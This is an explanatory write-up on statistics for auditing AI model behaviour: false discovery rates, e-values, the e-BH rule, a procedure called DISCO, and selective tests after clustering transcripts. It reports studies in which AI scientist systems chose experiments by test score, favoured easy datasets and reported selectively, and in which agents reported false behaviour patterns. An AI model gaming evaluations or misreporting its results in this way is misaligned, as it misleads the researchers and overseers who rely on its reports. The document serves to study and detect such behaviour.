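Madras and colleagues give the FDR range as about 0.4 to nearly 1, but individual settings varied more widely. Adaptive red teaming had an FDR of 0.08 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for word-count patterns, and 0.83 when Gemini 3.5 Flash did the same task.

Many of the false patterns sounded plausible. In one self-report search, the agent claimed that OpenAI's gpt-image-2 would often fail to mirror dense or fragmented patterns, but the model succeeded on 99 of 100 new attempts.

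### Estimating the FDR without an answer key

Nobody has a complete list of a model's real behaviour patterns, so Madras and colleagues estimated the FDR by replication. For each reported pattern, an agent with no access to the original search wrote 100 new prompts, ran them and calculated a p-value. The agent was told to try to disprove the pattern as well as to confirm it.

The simplest estimate counts a pattern as false if its replication p-value is above 0.05. This wrongly rejects real patterns that are too weak to show up in 100 runs. For example, if a model leaves out hedging words 40% of the time on some topic, against a baseline of 33%, the replication will miss the difference about 60% of the time.

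The main figures therefore come from the Storey estimator. The p-value of a false pattern is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, at least when the true rate equals the baseline, so about half of false patterns should have p-values above 0.5, while few real patterns will. Doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the number of false patterns, and dividing by the number of reported patterns gives the estimated false share. If an agent reports eight patterns and three have p-values above 0.5, the estimate is 6/8, or 75%.

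This method overestimates the FDR when the model does the opposite of what the agent claimed, because the p-values then cluster near 1 instead of spreading evenly between 0 and 1. If four of eight patterns are wrong in this way, the estimate is 100% instead of 50%. That probably explains some of the highest figures. On the hedging task, the Storey estimate was 1.00 for both self-report and repeated-sample probing, while the simple cut-off gave 0.81 and 0.76. Averaged over tasks, the two estimates were closer, and both show that agents' unsupported judgements are often wrong.

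### E-values

An agent usually retests a promising pattern, but with ordinary p-values each retest adds another chance of a false positive. If it tests a false pattern on three fresh batches of prompts and reports the lowest p-value, it has a 14% chance of reporting one below 0.05.

E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Unlike p-values, e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis when they are large.

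An analyst can convert a p-value p into an e-value with the formula E = κp^(κ−1), choosing κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.0001 gives an e-value of 50. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of E is the integral of κp^(κ−1) from 0 to 1, which is 1 for any such κ.

An e-value works like the balance of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, however many rounds they play and whenever they stop. The agent can multiply the e-values from fresh batches and use the running product to decide whether to continue. With κ = 0.5, p-values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.5 give e-values of 3.5, 2.2 and 0.7, and their product is 5.6. The weak third batch lowers the product, so the agent can't strengthen its evidence by testing repeatedly and ignoring its failures.

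### The e-BH rule

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their procedure, called e-BH, works as follows for K patterns and an FDR limit of α:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Multiply the k-th largest by k/K.
3. Find the largest k for which the result is at least 1/α.
4. Accept the k patterns with the largest e-values.

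If the agent doesn't know how many patterns it will test, K can be a maximum fixed in advance. If it tests fewer than K, the remainder count as patterns with an e-value of zero.

Suppose the limit is 0.1, so the result in step 3 must be at least 10, and the agent's only promising pattern has an e-value of 50. If the evaluator planned for five patterns, the result is 1 × 50/5 = 10, and the pattern passes. If the evaluator planned for 20, the result is 1 × 50/20 = 2.5, and the same pattern fails.

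| Patterns budgeted | Patterns accepted | E-value each needs | Equivalent p-value (κ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 50 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 1 | 200 | 0.000006 |
| 20 | 4 | 50 | 0.0001 |

This is much stricter than Benjamini–Hochberg, which would accept a lone finding at a p-value of 0.02 with five patterns, or 0.005 with 20. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH often keeps the FDR far below its limit and so misses real effects. Madras and colleagues recover some of these effects by multiplying each e-value by a "boost" factor, which they can calculate if they know how the e-value behaves under the null hypothesis.

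In return, e-BH keeps the FDR within its limit however the patterns overlap. Benjamini–Hochberg can exceed its limit by a factor of up to about log K when K tests depend on each other in unfavourable ways, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025). For 20 patterns, that factor is about 3.

The proof for e-BH is short. If the rule accepts k patterns, each has an e-value of at least K/(αk). Each false accepted pattern adds 1/k to the false share, and 1/k is at most α/K times that pattern's e-value. The false share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the false patterns tested. There are at most K of these e-values, and each averages at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α. The e-values don't have to be independent, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated.

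### Testing the agent's final list

The easiest way to use e-BH is to leave the agent's search unchanged and test the patterns it reports. Madras and colleagues gave each of the five search methods half of its usual budget of prompts, then divided the other half equally among the patterns it proposed to test them. With a budget of 900, an agent that proposed nine patterns would leave 50 fresh prompts for each. They converted the resulting p-values to e-values and applied e-BH with a limit of 0.1.

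Average FDRs fell to between 0.00 and 0.02 on the text tasks and between 0.07 and 0.19 on the image tasks. Some settings stayed well above the limit, such as self-report on the handedness task, where the FDR was 0.29. Madras and colleagues suggest that some patterns were not valid, verifiable hypotheses. If a pattern is vaguely worded, the first test and the replication may in effect test different claims.

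The methods also found 36% fewer true patterns on average (those that passed the replication at p ≤ 0.05). Some loss was likely, because the search had only half as many prompts and e-BH requires strong evidence. The loss was smallest for methods that had already found strong patterns. On text tasks, adaptive red teaming fell from 3.1 true patterns per run to 2.6, and uniform probing from 1.3 to 0.3.

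### Why the agent can't simply count its tests afterwards

Setting K too high raises the e-value each pattern needs. If the evaluator plans for 30 patterns and the agent tests only 10, the required e-value is three times what it would have been with K = 10. The e-BH proof treats K as fixed, so it may not apply if the evaluator instead uses the number of patterns actually tested, which can depend on chance results during an adaptive search.

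Suppose every pattern is false, and the agent stops as soon as e-BH would accept one, with K set to the number tested so far. At a limit of 0.1, a lone finding needs an e-value of 10 if it is the first pattern tested, 20 if it is the second, and so on. Let the e-value of the k-th pattern be 10k with probability 1/(10k), and otherwise zero, so that its average is 1, as the definition requires. The first pattern then has a 10% chance of passing, the second 5% and the third 3.3%. An agent prepared to test 20 patterns has a 31% chance of reporting a false one, because stopping at the first acceptance keeps K, and therefore the required e-value, low. With K fixed at 20 and all 20 patterns tested, the chance would be about 0.7%.

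### DISCO

Madras and colleagues designed a procedure called DISCO that can use the actual count because it limits what the agent learns during the search. Each round has five steps:

1. A selector, which is a language model, proposes a new pattern or returns to an earlier one.
2. If the pattern is new, another agent fixes the statistical test, its direction and the baseline.
3. A separate model call writes a batch of prompts, seeing only the task, the pattern and the prompts already used for it.
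4. The target model answers, a judge scores the replies, and the fixed test gives a p-value.
5. The program converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into the pattern's running total.

The selector can see the wording of each earlier pattern, how many rounds that pattern has had, and whether its running e-value was weak, moderate or strong after each round. In the experiments, weak meant below 0.99 and strong meant at least 50. The selector never sees the target model's replies or the exact e-values.

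DISCO also freezes a pattern when its e-value reaches 50 or after three rounds, and the selector can't test a frozen pattern again. In these experiments, DISCO also dropped any pattern that fell into the weak range. With κ = 0.5, a first-round p-value above about 0.26 would be enough. When the budget runs out, DISCO applies e-BH with K equal to the number of patterns tested.

This works because the selector's later choices can depend on a pattern's results only through the ranges. Once the ranges are known, the exact e-value of a false pattern carries no further information about how many patterns the selector went on to test. The proof can then treat the count as if it were fixed, at the price of two adjustments:

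FDR ≤ α × E_A + K_max × P_H

Here E_A is the average e-value of a false pattern that has stayed below the freezing threshold, taken at the permitted number of rounds where that average is highest. P_H is the chance that a false pattern reaches the threshold within the permitted rounds, and K_max is the largest number of patterns the budget allows. Madras and colleagues estimate E_A and P_H by simulating 100,000 false patterns.

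With α = 0.05, up to 30 patterns, κ = 0.5 and a freezing threshold of 200, the bound is 0.05 × 1.00 + 30 × 0.00006, or about 0.052. With κ = 0.2 and a threshold of 50, it is 0.05 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.0026, or about 0.12. If the bound is too high, the evaluator can run e-BH with a smaller α.

The experiments used a version of the guarantee that DISCO calculates after the run, from the number of patterns tested and the rounds each received. It keeps the FDR within 0.1 if no false pattern reached the freezing threshold. The estimated chance that one did averaged about 3% and never exceeded 6.1%. Even if every pattern reported in the runs where this happened were false, the overall FDR would be at most about 0.13.

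### How well DISCO worked

The next table compares DISCO with its closest alternatives, by the average number of true patterns per run.

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five search methods, followed by e-BH | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Round-by-round search, e-BH with K fixed at the maximum | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Round-by-round search, no FDR guarantee | 7.9 | 5.9 |

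DISCO's estimated FDR was at most 0.02 in every setting, well below the limit of 0.1. With a limit of 0.025, it would have lost only about 8% of its true patterns on text tasks and 4% on image tasks.

The comparison with the five search methods isn't entirely fair, because they could submit only about eight patterns per run on average, while DISCO reported 13 on the handedness task. DISCO also did no better than some of them in two settings. On the symmetry task, it found 1.05 true patterns per run, compared with 1.25 for the investigator agent followed by e-BH. The comparison with a fixed K tests DISCO's main idea more directly, although the selector in the fixed-K method could also read replies.

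Hiding the replies did not seem to hurt the search. A variant of DISCO that showed the selector exact e-values and details of the replies found 5.3 true patterns per run on text tasks, compared with 8.9 for the version with three ranges. On image tasks the two were nearly equal. But the extra information weakens the variant's guarantee, so this comparison doesn't show that withholding information improves a search.

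The method without an FDR guarantee accepts any pattern whose e-value reaches 10. A false pattern has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching that value. This limits the error for each pattern, but if 95 of 100 tested patterns are false, up to 9.5 of them could pass on average, alongside at most five real ones. The method exceeded its FDR limits in simulations where real patterns were rare. In the experiments with language models, its estimated FDR averaged just 0.01, perhaps because the agents proposed many patterns that were real.

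### What the guarantee leaves out

An agent using DISCO cannot revise a pattern and keep the evidence collected for the old version. If the agent narrows "backups" to "old backups", the new pattern starts with an e-value of 1 and must be tested on fresh prompts. Madras and colleagues leave reusing data and modifying hypotheses to future work.

The proof also assumes that, given a prompt, the target's reply doesn't depend on earlier prompts or replies. This is reasonable for a fixed model answering separate questions, but it can fail for agents that share an environment, as they did in the AISI incident. The p-values must also have a known distribution when the null hypothesis is true, although a weaker version of the guarantee needs only valid p-values.

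A pattern may hold only for the kind of prompts used in the search. The replication agent wrote new prompts, but it ran on the same model as the search agent, so both sets of prompts may reflect that model's tendencies. A false pattern can also replicate if the judge makes the same mistake in both stages.

Accepting a pattern means only that the behaviour occurs more often or less often than the baseline rate. The agent chooses that baseline within the task's instructions, and a very low one makes it easy to support a claim that the behaviour is more common. Estimating the actual rate still requires held-out runs.

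Most of the tested behaviours were harmless and common. The closest to a safety problem was stating contested claims without hedging. Serious anomalies may be far rarer. In the word-count task, DISCO would give a pattern at most 90 runs, and a behaviour that occurs in 0.12% of runs has only a 10% chance of appearing even once in 90. The method could still detect a kind of prompt that often causes such behaviour, but the selector would have to think of that kind of prompt with little help from the results.

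### AI scientist systems that select by test score

An agent can also introduce selection after its experiments are finished, when it decides which ones to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied this in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI scientist systems that plan experiments, run them and write papers about the results.

Luo and colleagues invented a task that could not have appeared in the underlying language models' training data: learning a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. From each of 20 research projects, they took five candidate experiments that ranked clearly from best to worst on training, validation and test data. A researcher should choose among candidates by their validation results and use the test data only once, to measure the chosen candidate.

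They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged. Each system chose among the original and the altered candidates 10 times per project, for 200 choices in each condition.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
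|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the test scores were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst validation results and the best test score almost half the time. If the systems had ignored the test scores, the reversal would not have changed their choices.

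The published significance tests treat the 200 choices as independent, although they come from only 20 projects. The main result doesn't depend on that assumption. The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst-ranked candidate 98 times in the reversed condition and never in the original one. Since each project contributed 10 choices, at least 10 of the 20 projects were affected. Agent Laboratory chose the best-ranked candidate 70 fewer times in the reversed condition, so at least seven of its projects were affected.

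The experiment shows that the systems used the wrong rule for selection, but it doesn't measure how much they inflated published results. With 10,000 test items, the inflation may be small. If five candidates all have a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the best test score will exceed 80% by about 0.5 points on average. With 100 test items, the excess would be about 4.7 points. The reversed scores also created a sharper conflict than a system would usually face.

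Luo and colleagues also found selection at an earlier stage, when agents chose their data sets. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each of 20 data sets while planning its experiments, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't see those scores. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy data sets, but in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list.

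### Detecting what an agent left out

Readers are unlikely to detect this kind of selection from a finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to identify post-hoc selection in 200 projects, half of which contained it. Using the paper alone, the model was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 70% of the time, catching 67% of the affected projects but also flagging 27% of the others. At those rates, if one project in ten were affected, nearly four in five flags would be false alarms.

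Reviewers have similar trouble with analyses that are individually defensible. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents the same data and question but different personas, and the agents often reached opposite conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. An independent AI review of the reports' methods passed 86% of them, and a majority of human experts passed 78%.

Complete logs would help, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, reports that typical systems do not record the comparisons they discard. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes two 2026 case studies that point to selective reporting rather than fabrication, which suggests that the problem continued beyond the systems tested in 2025. To avoid relying on the agent's own account, an evaluator can have the surrounding program count every test, as DISCO does, and withhold test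 scores until the agent has chosen what to report.

If an agent has already searched freely, the evaluator may still be able to correct its p-value. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes replaying the agent to estimate how it selects results, then adjusting the reported p-value for this selection. The corrected p-value is valid only in the limit of large samples, and it comes with a confidence band because the number of replays is limited. Coding agents sometimes avoid selective reporting without being told to, but this provides no statistical guarantee.

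## Why can a held-out test still fail after clustering?

Held-out data can fail to correct for post-hoc selection when the pattern is a cluster. To compare two clusters on new transcripts, an evaluator first has to assign each transcript to a cluster. If that assignment uses the feature being compared, the test is circular again.

### Why fresh data don't remove the circularity

Gao and colleagues also ran their single-population simulation with held-out data. They clustered some of the points and assigned each held-out point to a cluster using its three nearest neighbours among the clustered points. They compared the clusters using only the held-out points, and the classical test still rejected the true null hypothesis far too often. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, got the same result with another clustering algorithm.

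Suppose the analyst who split 100 hostility scores at the median in the earlier example applies the same cut-off to 100 fresh transcripts from the same population. The mean scores of the two halves will again differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, with a t statistic of about 13. The fresh scores are independent of the old ones, but the gap reappears because each fresh transcript's score determines which half it joins.

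The difference in scores between the clusters doesn't show that there are two kinds of transcript, because dividing transcripts by score ensures that one group scores higher than the other. Gao and colleagues treat each measurement as a true mean plus noise, and their null hypothesis is that the true means are equal, on average, in the two clusters. In a single population all the true means are the same, so sorting by measured value produces clusters that differ only in noise.

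Using many features weakens the effect without removing it. Suppose an analyst standardises q unrelated features, adds them up for each transcript and splits the transcripts at the median total. The expected gap between the two halves in any one feature is then 1.6/√q standard deviations. With three features, the gap is 0.92, and 100 fresh transcripts give a t statistic of about 5. With 100 features, the gap is 0.16. A test on 100 fresh transcripts will rarely detect a gap that small, but 10,000 transcripts give a t of about 8.

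The mistake is common in genetics, where researchers cluster cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters. Chen and Witten point out that Seurat, a leading software package for such data, runs this test with only a note that users should interpret the p-values cautiously.

### What an evaluator can ask about a cluster

Whether held-out data are enough depends on what the evaluator wants to know about the cluster.

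| Question | Transcript example | What a valid answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| How common are transcripts that fit the cluster's description? | The agent deletes files that the user didn't mention | A frozen description and fresh transcripts |
| Do two clusters differ in an outcome that played no part in assigning transcripts? | Clusters of prompts by topic, compared by the anomaly rate of the replies | Held-out transcripts and an ordinary test |
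| Do two clusters differ in a feature that helped to assign transcripts? | Clusters based partly on a judge's anomaly score, compared by that score | A method that accounts for the clustering |

To measure how common a cluster is, the evaluator writes a description of it and has a judge apply that description to fresh transcripts. If 7 of 5,000 fit, the estimate is 0.14%, with a 95% interval of 0.07% to 0.29%. The judge may read the replies when deciding what fits, because the evaluator is only counting the matching transcripts, not claiming that they differ from the others in some further way.

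Suppose the evaluator clusters prompts by topic, fixes the rule for assigning prompts to clusters, and then runs 500 new prompts about backups and 500 about other subjects, once each. If 6% of the backup runs and 2% of the others are anomalous, an ordinary test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.001. That test is valid because each prompt's cluster was fixed before the model replied.

Leaving the outcome out of the clustering inputs isn't always enough. As in the earlier disk-space example, an algorithm that clusters replies by their text tends to group similar misbehaviour together, whatever the prompts were. Such a cluster will have a high anomaly rate on fresh transcripts too.

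If the anomaly score is an input to the clustering, the clusters will tend to differ in score by construction. Suppose an analyst clusters transcripts by length, number of tool calls and a judge's anomaly score, and finds a "suspicious" cluster that averages 7 out of 10 and an "ordinary" one that averages 2. The clustering rule will tend to assign new transcripts with high scores to the suspicious cluster, so a gap will reappear however many the analyst collects. The easiest solution is to cluster by length and number of tool calls alone, then compare the scores on held-out transcripts. A difference would then show that the score is related to length or tool use.

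### Selective inference, step by step

Sometimes the analyst can't leave the tested features out, because the question is whether two clusters are distinct in the very features that define them. Gao and colleagues' solution uses all the data for both clustering and testing, but changes what the test compares the observed difference with. It works as follows:

1. **State the null hypothesis.** Each transcript is a list of q numbers. Each number is a true mean plus normally distributed noise with a known standard deviation σ. The null hypothesis is that the average true mean is the same in both clusters.
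2. **Measure the distance.** Call the distance between the two clusters' observed averages d.
3. **Perturb the data.** Imagine changing the distance from d to some other value φ by sliding the two clusters together or apart along the line between their averages. Each cluster keeps its shape, and no other transcript moves.
4. **Repeat the clustering.** Let S be the set of all values of φ for which the algorithm would still return the same two clusters.
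5. **Calculate the p-value within that set.**

p = P(φ ≥ d and φ is in S) ÷ P(φ is in S)

Here φ has the distribution that the distance would have under the null hypothesis if the two groups had been fixed in advance. If the clusters contain n₁ and n₂ transcripts, φ is distributed as σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) times χ_q, the length of a vector of q independent standard normal numbers.

The ordinary p-value is P(φ ≥ d), the chance that two groups fixed in advance would be at least d apart. The selective p-value is the chance that the clusters would be at least that far apart, counting only data sets that would have produced those clusters. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the observed distance was 4, and S contained every distance of 2.8 or more.

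Suppose there are two features, σ is 1 and each cluster has 20 transcripts. The formula for P(φ ≥ t) then simplifies to exp(−t²/0.2). If d is 1.8, the ordinary p-value is exp(−16.2), or about one in 11 million. If the algorithm would have found the same clusters only at distances of 1.7 or more, the selective p-value is exp(−16.2)/exp(−14.45), or about 0.17, because almost any data set that produced these clusters would have put them nearly as far apart. If the algorithm would have found them at any distance of 1.2 or more, the selective p-value would be exp(−9), or about 0.0001, for the same observed distance.

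Gao and colleagues prove that this test controls the selective Type I error rate. Among data sets for which the algorithm returns the tested clusters, a test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis exactly 5% of the time. The proof requires holding the clusters' shapes and the direction between them fixed, as in step 3. This makes the calculation possible but may reduce the test's power.

### How well the test works

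Hierarchical clustering starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. In simulations of 150 points from a single population, with 2 to 100 features and four versions of this method, the selective p-values were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as they should be. When the data contained three real groups, the test's power rose with the distance between them.

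Gao and colleagues also clustered 107 female penguins by bill and flipper length, and compared the four clusters with more than one bird.

| Clusters | Mostly the same species? | Ordinary p-value | Selective p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | 0.004 | 0.59 |
| 1 and 3 | No | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 and 4 | No | 0.001 | 0.71 |
| 2 and 3 | No | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.07 |
| 2 and 4 | No | 0.00004 | 0.29 |
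| 3 and 4 | No | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000002 |

The ordinary test wrongly found a difference between two clusters of the same species, and the selective test did not. But the selective test missed three of the five differences between species at the 5% level, even though the clusters look far apart on a plot. In these cases the observed distance was close to the lower end of S, so clustering would not have found these groups if they had been slightly closer together. A large selective p-value is therefore weak evidence that two clusters are the same.

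The test did better on gene activity in blood cells. When Gao and colleagues clustered 600 cells from one type into three groups, the ordinary p-values were all below 10⁻³⁰⁷, while the selective ones ranged from 0.20 to 0.70. When they clustered 200 cells from each of three types, the algorithm recovered the types almost exactly and every selective p-value was below 10⁻²⁷.

Neufeld and colleagues describe the same weakness for confidence intervals. If the data only narrowly led to a question being selected, little information remains for answering it, and the interval can be extremely wide. They report that adding a small amount of random noise to the data before selection can make the intervals much shorter, but the analyst must then derive a new distribution for each selection rule.

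### K-means and single features

Chen and Witten studied K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Many different sequences of assignments can lead to the same final clusters, so finding every perturbed data set that gives those clusters could take an impractical amount of computation. They therefore consider only perturbed data sets that give the same assignments at every step. The test remains valid, but it has less power because it excludes data sets that reach the same clusters through different assignments.

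An analyst may want to know whether one particular feature, such as the judge's anomaly score, differs between clusters, but rejecting Gao and colleagues' null hypothesis shows only that the clusters differ in some combination of features. For single features, Gao and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Zhang and colleagues, which clusters one part of the data, assigns the other part to those clusters, and corrects the test for the assignment. The drawback is that the analyst clusters only some of the transcripts.

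### When the amount of noise is unknown

The formula above assumes that σ is known and that every feature has the same amount of independent noise. In practice, features have different amounts of noise and tend to vary together, so an analyst needs their covariance matrix, which records each feature's variance and how each pair varies together. Chen and Gao (2026) show in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* that two natural ways to estimate this matrix both cause problems.

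If an analyst estimates the noise from the spread within clusters, the estimate is too low, because k-means forms clusters that make that spread small. With this estimate, Chen and Witten's test rejected 16.1% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level in data from a single population. If the analyst instead uses the spread of the whole data set, the distance between any real groups inflates the estimate, and the test loses power. In one simulation with real groups, the test detected 18% of the differences, compared with 78% when it used the true covariance.

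Chen and Gao avoid the estimate. They hold all the other points fixed, as well as the average and sample covariance of the points in the two tested clusters taken together. Under their null hypothesis, every arrangement of the tested points with that average and covariance is equally likely, whatever the true covariance is. They therefore rotate the tested points at random within these limits and keep only the arrangements for which the algorithm returns the same two clusters. The p-value is the share of kept arrangements in which the clusters are at least as separate as in the real data. Chen and Gao measure separation by Hotelling's T², which compares the distance between the clusters' averages with the spread within the clusters.

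The arrangements come from a chain of random rotations, each starting from the last, so neighbouring arrangements are similar. Treating the chain as if it had covered all the possible arrangements led to Type I error rates as high as 19% at the 5% level. Chen and Gao solve this by placing the real data at a random position in the chain and basing the p-value on the data's rank. This test is valid however slowly the chain moves, though a slow chain gives it less power.

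In the simulations above, the new test rejected 5.7% of 900 true null hypotheses at the 5% level and detected 99% of the differences between real groups. It outperformed Chen and Witten's test with the true covariance because it requires only the final clusters to match, not the assignments at every step. It also works with any clustering algorithm that always gives the same result for the same data.

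The new test has drawbacks. Its stricter null hypothesis is that all the points in both clusters share one true mean. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that the two clusters' averages differ, since the points within one cluster could have different means. The number of points in the two clusters must also exceed the number of features by at least two. With 200 points, computing one p-value took about 2 to 5 seconds.

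A faster version of the test holds more of the data fixed, so it has less power. Chen and Gao grouped 72 samples from leukaemia patients into three clusters, one mostly of one type of leukaemia and two mostly of another. The main test distinguished the first cluster from each of the other two, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.015. The faster version gave 0.97 and 0.21 for the same comparisons.

### A test on text embeddings

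Gao and colleagues, Chen and Witten, and Chen and Gao apply their tests mostly to biological data. Chen and Gao also analysed a set of drug reviews, the closest example to AI transcripts. They used a language model to turn each review into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the text. They then reduced each embedding to 20 numbers, using other reviews to choose how to do the reduction.

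They first took 300 drug reviews, 100 each for depression, birth control and acne. K-means found three clusters, each with at least 91% of its reviews about a single use. The main test distinguished all three pairs of clusters, with p-values of 0.005 or less, and the faster version distinguished two. Chen and Witten's test, with the covariance estimated from the whole data set, distinguished none.

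They then used k-means to divide 75 negative reviews of birth control into two clusters. An ordinary test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹³, while the main test gave 0.14. The second result looks right if the reviews have no real subgroups, but nobody knows whether that is true. Some patients might complain about mood and others about bleeding, for example. The successful example was also fairly easy, because its reviews concerned three unrelated medical conditions. An evaluator might want to know whether replies about the same task show two kinds of behaviour, which is probably harder to detect.

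### Data thinning

Ordinary splitting fails after clustering because the same measurements are used to assign each held-out transcript to a cluster and then to compare the clusters. Data thinning avoids this by splitting every measurement in two, so that each transcript appears in both parts. The analyst clusters the transcripts using the first part of each measurement, keeps the labels, and compares the clusters using the second part.

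Neufeld and colleagues explain how this works for a measurement Y that has a normal distribution with mean μ and known variance σ². The analyst chooses a fraction ε between 0 and 1, draws a random number ζ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and calculates:

- the part for clustering, εY + ζ
- the part for testing, (1 − ε)Y − ζ

The two parts add up to Y. Their covariance is ε(1 − ε)σ² − ε(1 − ε)σ² = 0, so for normal data they are independent. The fraction ε is the share of the information used for clustering.

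For example, suppose a transcript has a hostility score of 6, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and ε is 0.5. The analyst draws ζ with a standard deviation of 1 and gets 0.7. The clustering part is 3 + 0.7 = 3.7, and the testing part is 3 − 0.7 = 2.3. Each estimates half the true mean, so doubling them gives separate estimates of 7.4 and 4.6. If this transcript joins a hostile cluster partly because of the 0.7, the testing part doesn't repeat that error.

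Thinning requires the correct standard deviation, σ. If the analyst assumes σ is 1 when it is really 2, the two parts have a correlation of 0.6, and some of the circularity returns. Chen and Gao tried thinning with a covariance estimated from the data, and it rejected only about 2% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level, which is safe but suggests a loss of power. Thinning also makes the clustering worse, because the algorithm has noisier data to work with.

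For counts of anomalies, thinning amounts to dividing the runs. Neufeld and colleagues include the binomial among the distributions that an analyst can thin. Suppose a prompt produces three anomalies in 10 independent runs. Thinning that count in half is equivalent to picking five of the 10 runs at random and counting their anomalies. An evaluator who still has the runs can therefore randomly split each prompt's 10 runs into two groups of five, cluster the prompts by the anomalies in one group, and compare the clusters using the other.

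Neufeld and colleagues note that a single yes/no result can't be split into two independent parts that both give information about p, the chance of a yes. Suppose A and B are independent parts made from one result. The chance that A takes a particular value is a₀ + p(a₁ − a₀), where a₁ is the chance of that value after a yes and a₀ is the chance after a no. The same is true of B, with b₁ and b₀. Because A and B are independent, the chance of getting both values is the product, which contains the term p²(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀). But the original result has only two possibilities, so this chance can't involve p². The term must therefore be zero for every pair of values, which means that A or B has the same distribution after a yes as after a no and gives no information about p.

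A log of user conversations usually contains one run of each prompt, so an evaluator can't thin the log's anomaly labels. A related method, data fission, can split a yes/no result into two dependent parts, but Neufeld and colleagues say that analysing these parts can be surprisingly difficult and can't be done with standard software.

### Limits for AI transcripts

The selective tests assume normally distributed noise, but features of transcripts often don't fit that assumption. For example, an anomaly label is 0 or 1, and a number of tool calls can't be negative. Chen and Gao ran their tests on data with moderate departures from normality. After k-means, the false rejection rate stayed within the intended 5% when the noise produced more extreme values than a normal distribution would, and was at most 7.1% when 5% of the entries were cut off at zero. After average-linkage hierarchical clustering,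 extreme values made the tests reject true null hypotheses too often. Because the departures were moderate, even the k-means results don't show that the tests are reliable for a table consisting mainly of yes/no labels.

Embeddings often have hundreds of features, while clusters of anomalous transcripts tend to be small. With clusters of 9 and 20 transcripts, Chen and Gao's test can use at most 27 features. The analyst therefore has to compress the embeddings heavily, and may lose whatever made the transcripts unusual.

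The null hypothesis may also be less interesting for transcripts than for cells. A transcript's true mean is, in effect, the average embedding over many runs of the same prompt. Two prompts about different subjects will have different means even if the model behaves equally well on both. A significant difference between two clusters may therefore show only that users asked about different things, not that either cluster contains misbehaviour.

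Evaluators often ask a language model to read each cluster and name it. A selective p-value applies to the list of transcripts in the cluster, not to the name. If the model names a cluster "the agent hides its actions" because of a few vivid examples, the cluster can be statistically distinct even though the agent hides nothing in most of its transcripts. To test the name, the evaluator has to have a judge decide whether it describes each of a set of fresh transcripts.

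If a language model forms the clusters by reading the text, the selective tests don't apply in their present form. They require repeating the clustering on perturbed data, but a perturbed embedding has no corresponding text for the model to read.

Analysts also often try several embeddings, algorithms and numbers of clusters before choosing the clearest picture. The selective p-value accounts for the final clustering but not for the choice among clusterings. Chen and Gao warn similarly about choosing the two clusters that look most separate, and say the calculation would have to include the probability of that choice. Neufeld and colleagues say this kind of inference is unlikely to suit a question from an unrecorded, improvised exploration, because nobody can state exactly what the selection was.

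An analyst who lists the clusterings in advance can still correct for the choice. Five clusterings with three clusters each give 15 pairs to compare, so the Bonferroni threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.003. However, the selective test already misses many real differences at 0.05, and it will miss more at 0.003.

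## How can an overall rate be estimated from flagged cases?

An evaluator with 100,000 transcripts usually can't pay people to read them all, so a screener, such as a keyword search or a cheap AI judge, flags the suspicious ones for review. The anomaly rate is much higher among flagged transcripts than overall, but the flagged cases can still contribute to an unbiased estimate of the overall rate if every transcript, flagged or not, had a known, non-zero chance of being reviewed.

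### Weighting cases by inclusion probability

A transcript's inclusion probability, π, is the chance that the evaluator picks it for review. If the evaluator picks every flagged transcript and a random 2% of the rest, π is 1 for each flagged transcript and 0.02 for each of the others.

Each confirmed case then counts as 1/π cases. A case with a 2% chance of review counts as 50, because for every such case that reviewers find, there are on average 49 that they never read. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after the two statisticians who introduced it in 1952, adds up these weights and divides by the total number of transcripts, N:

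estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

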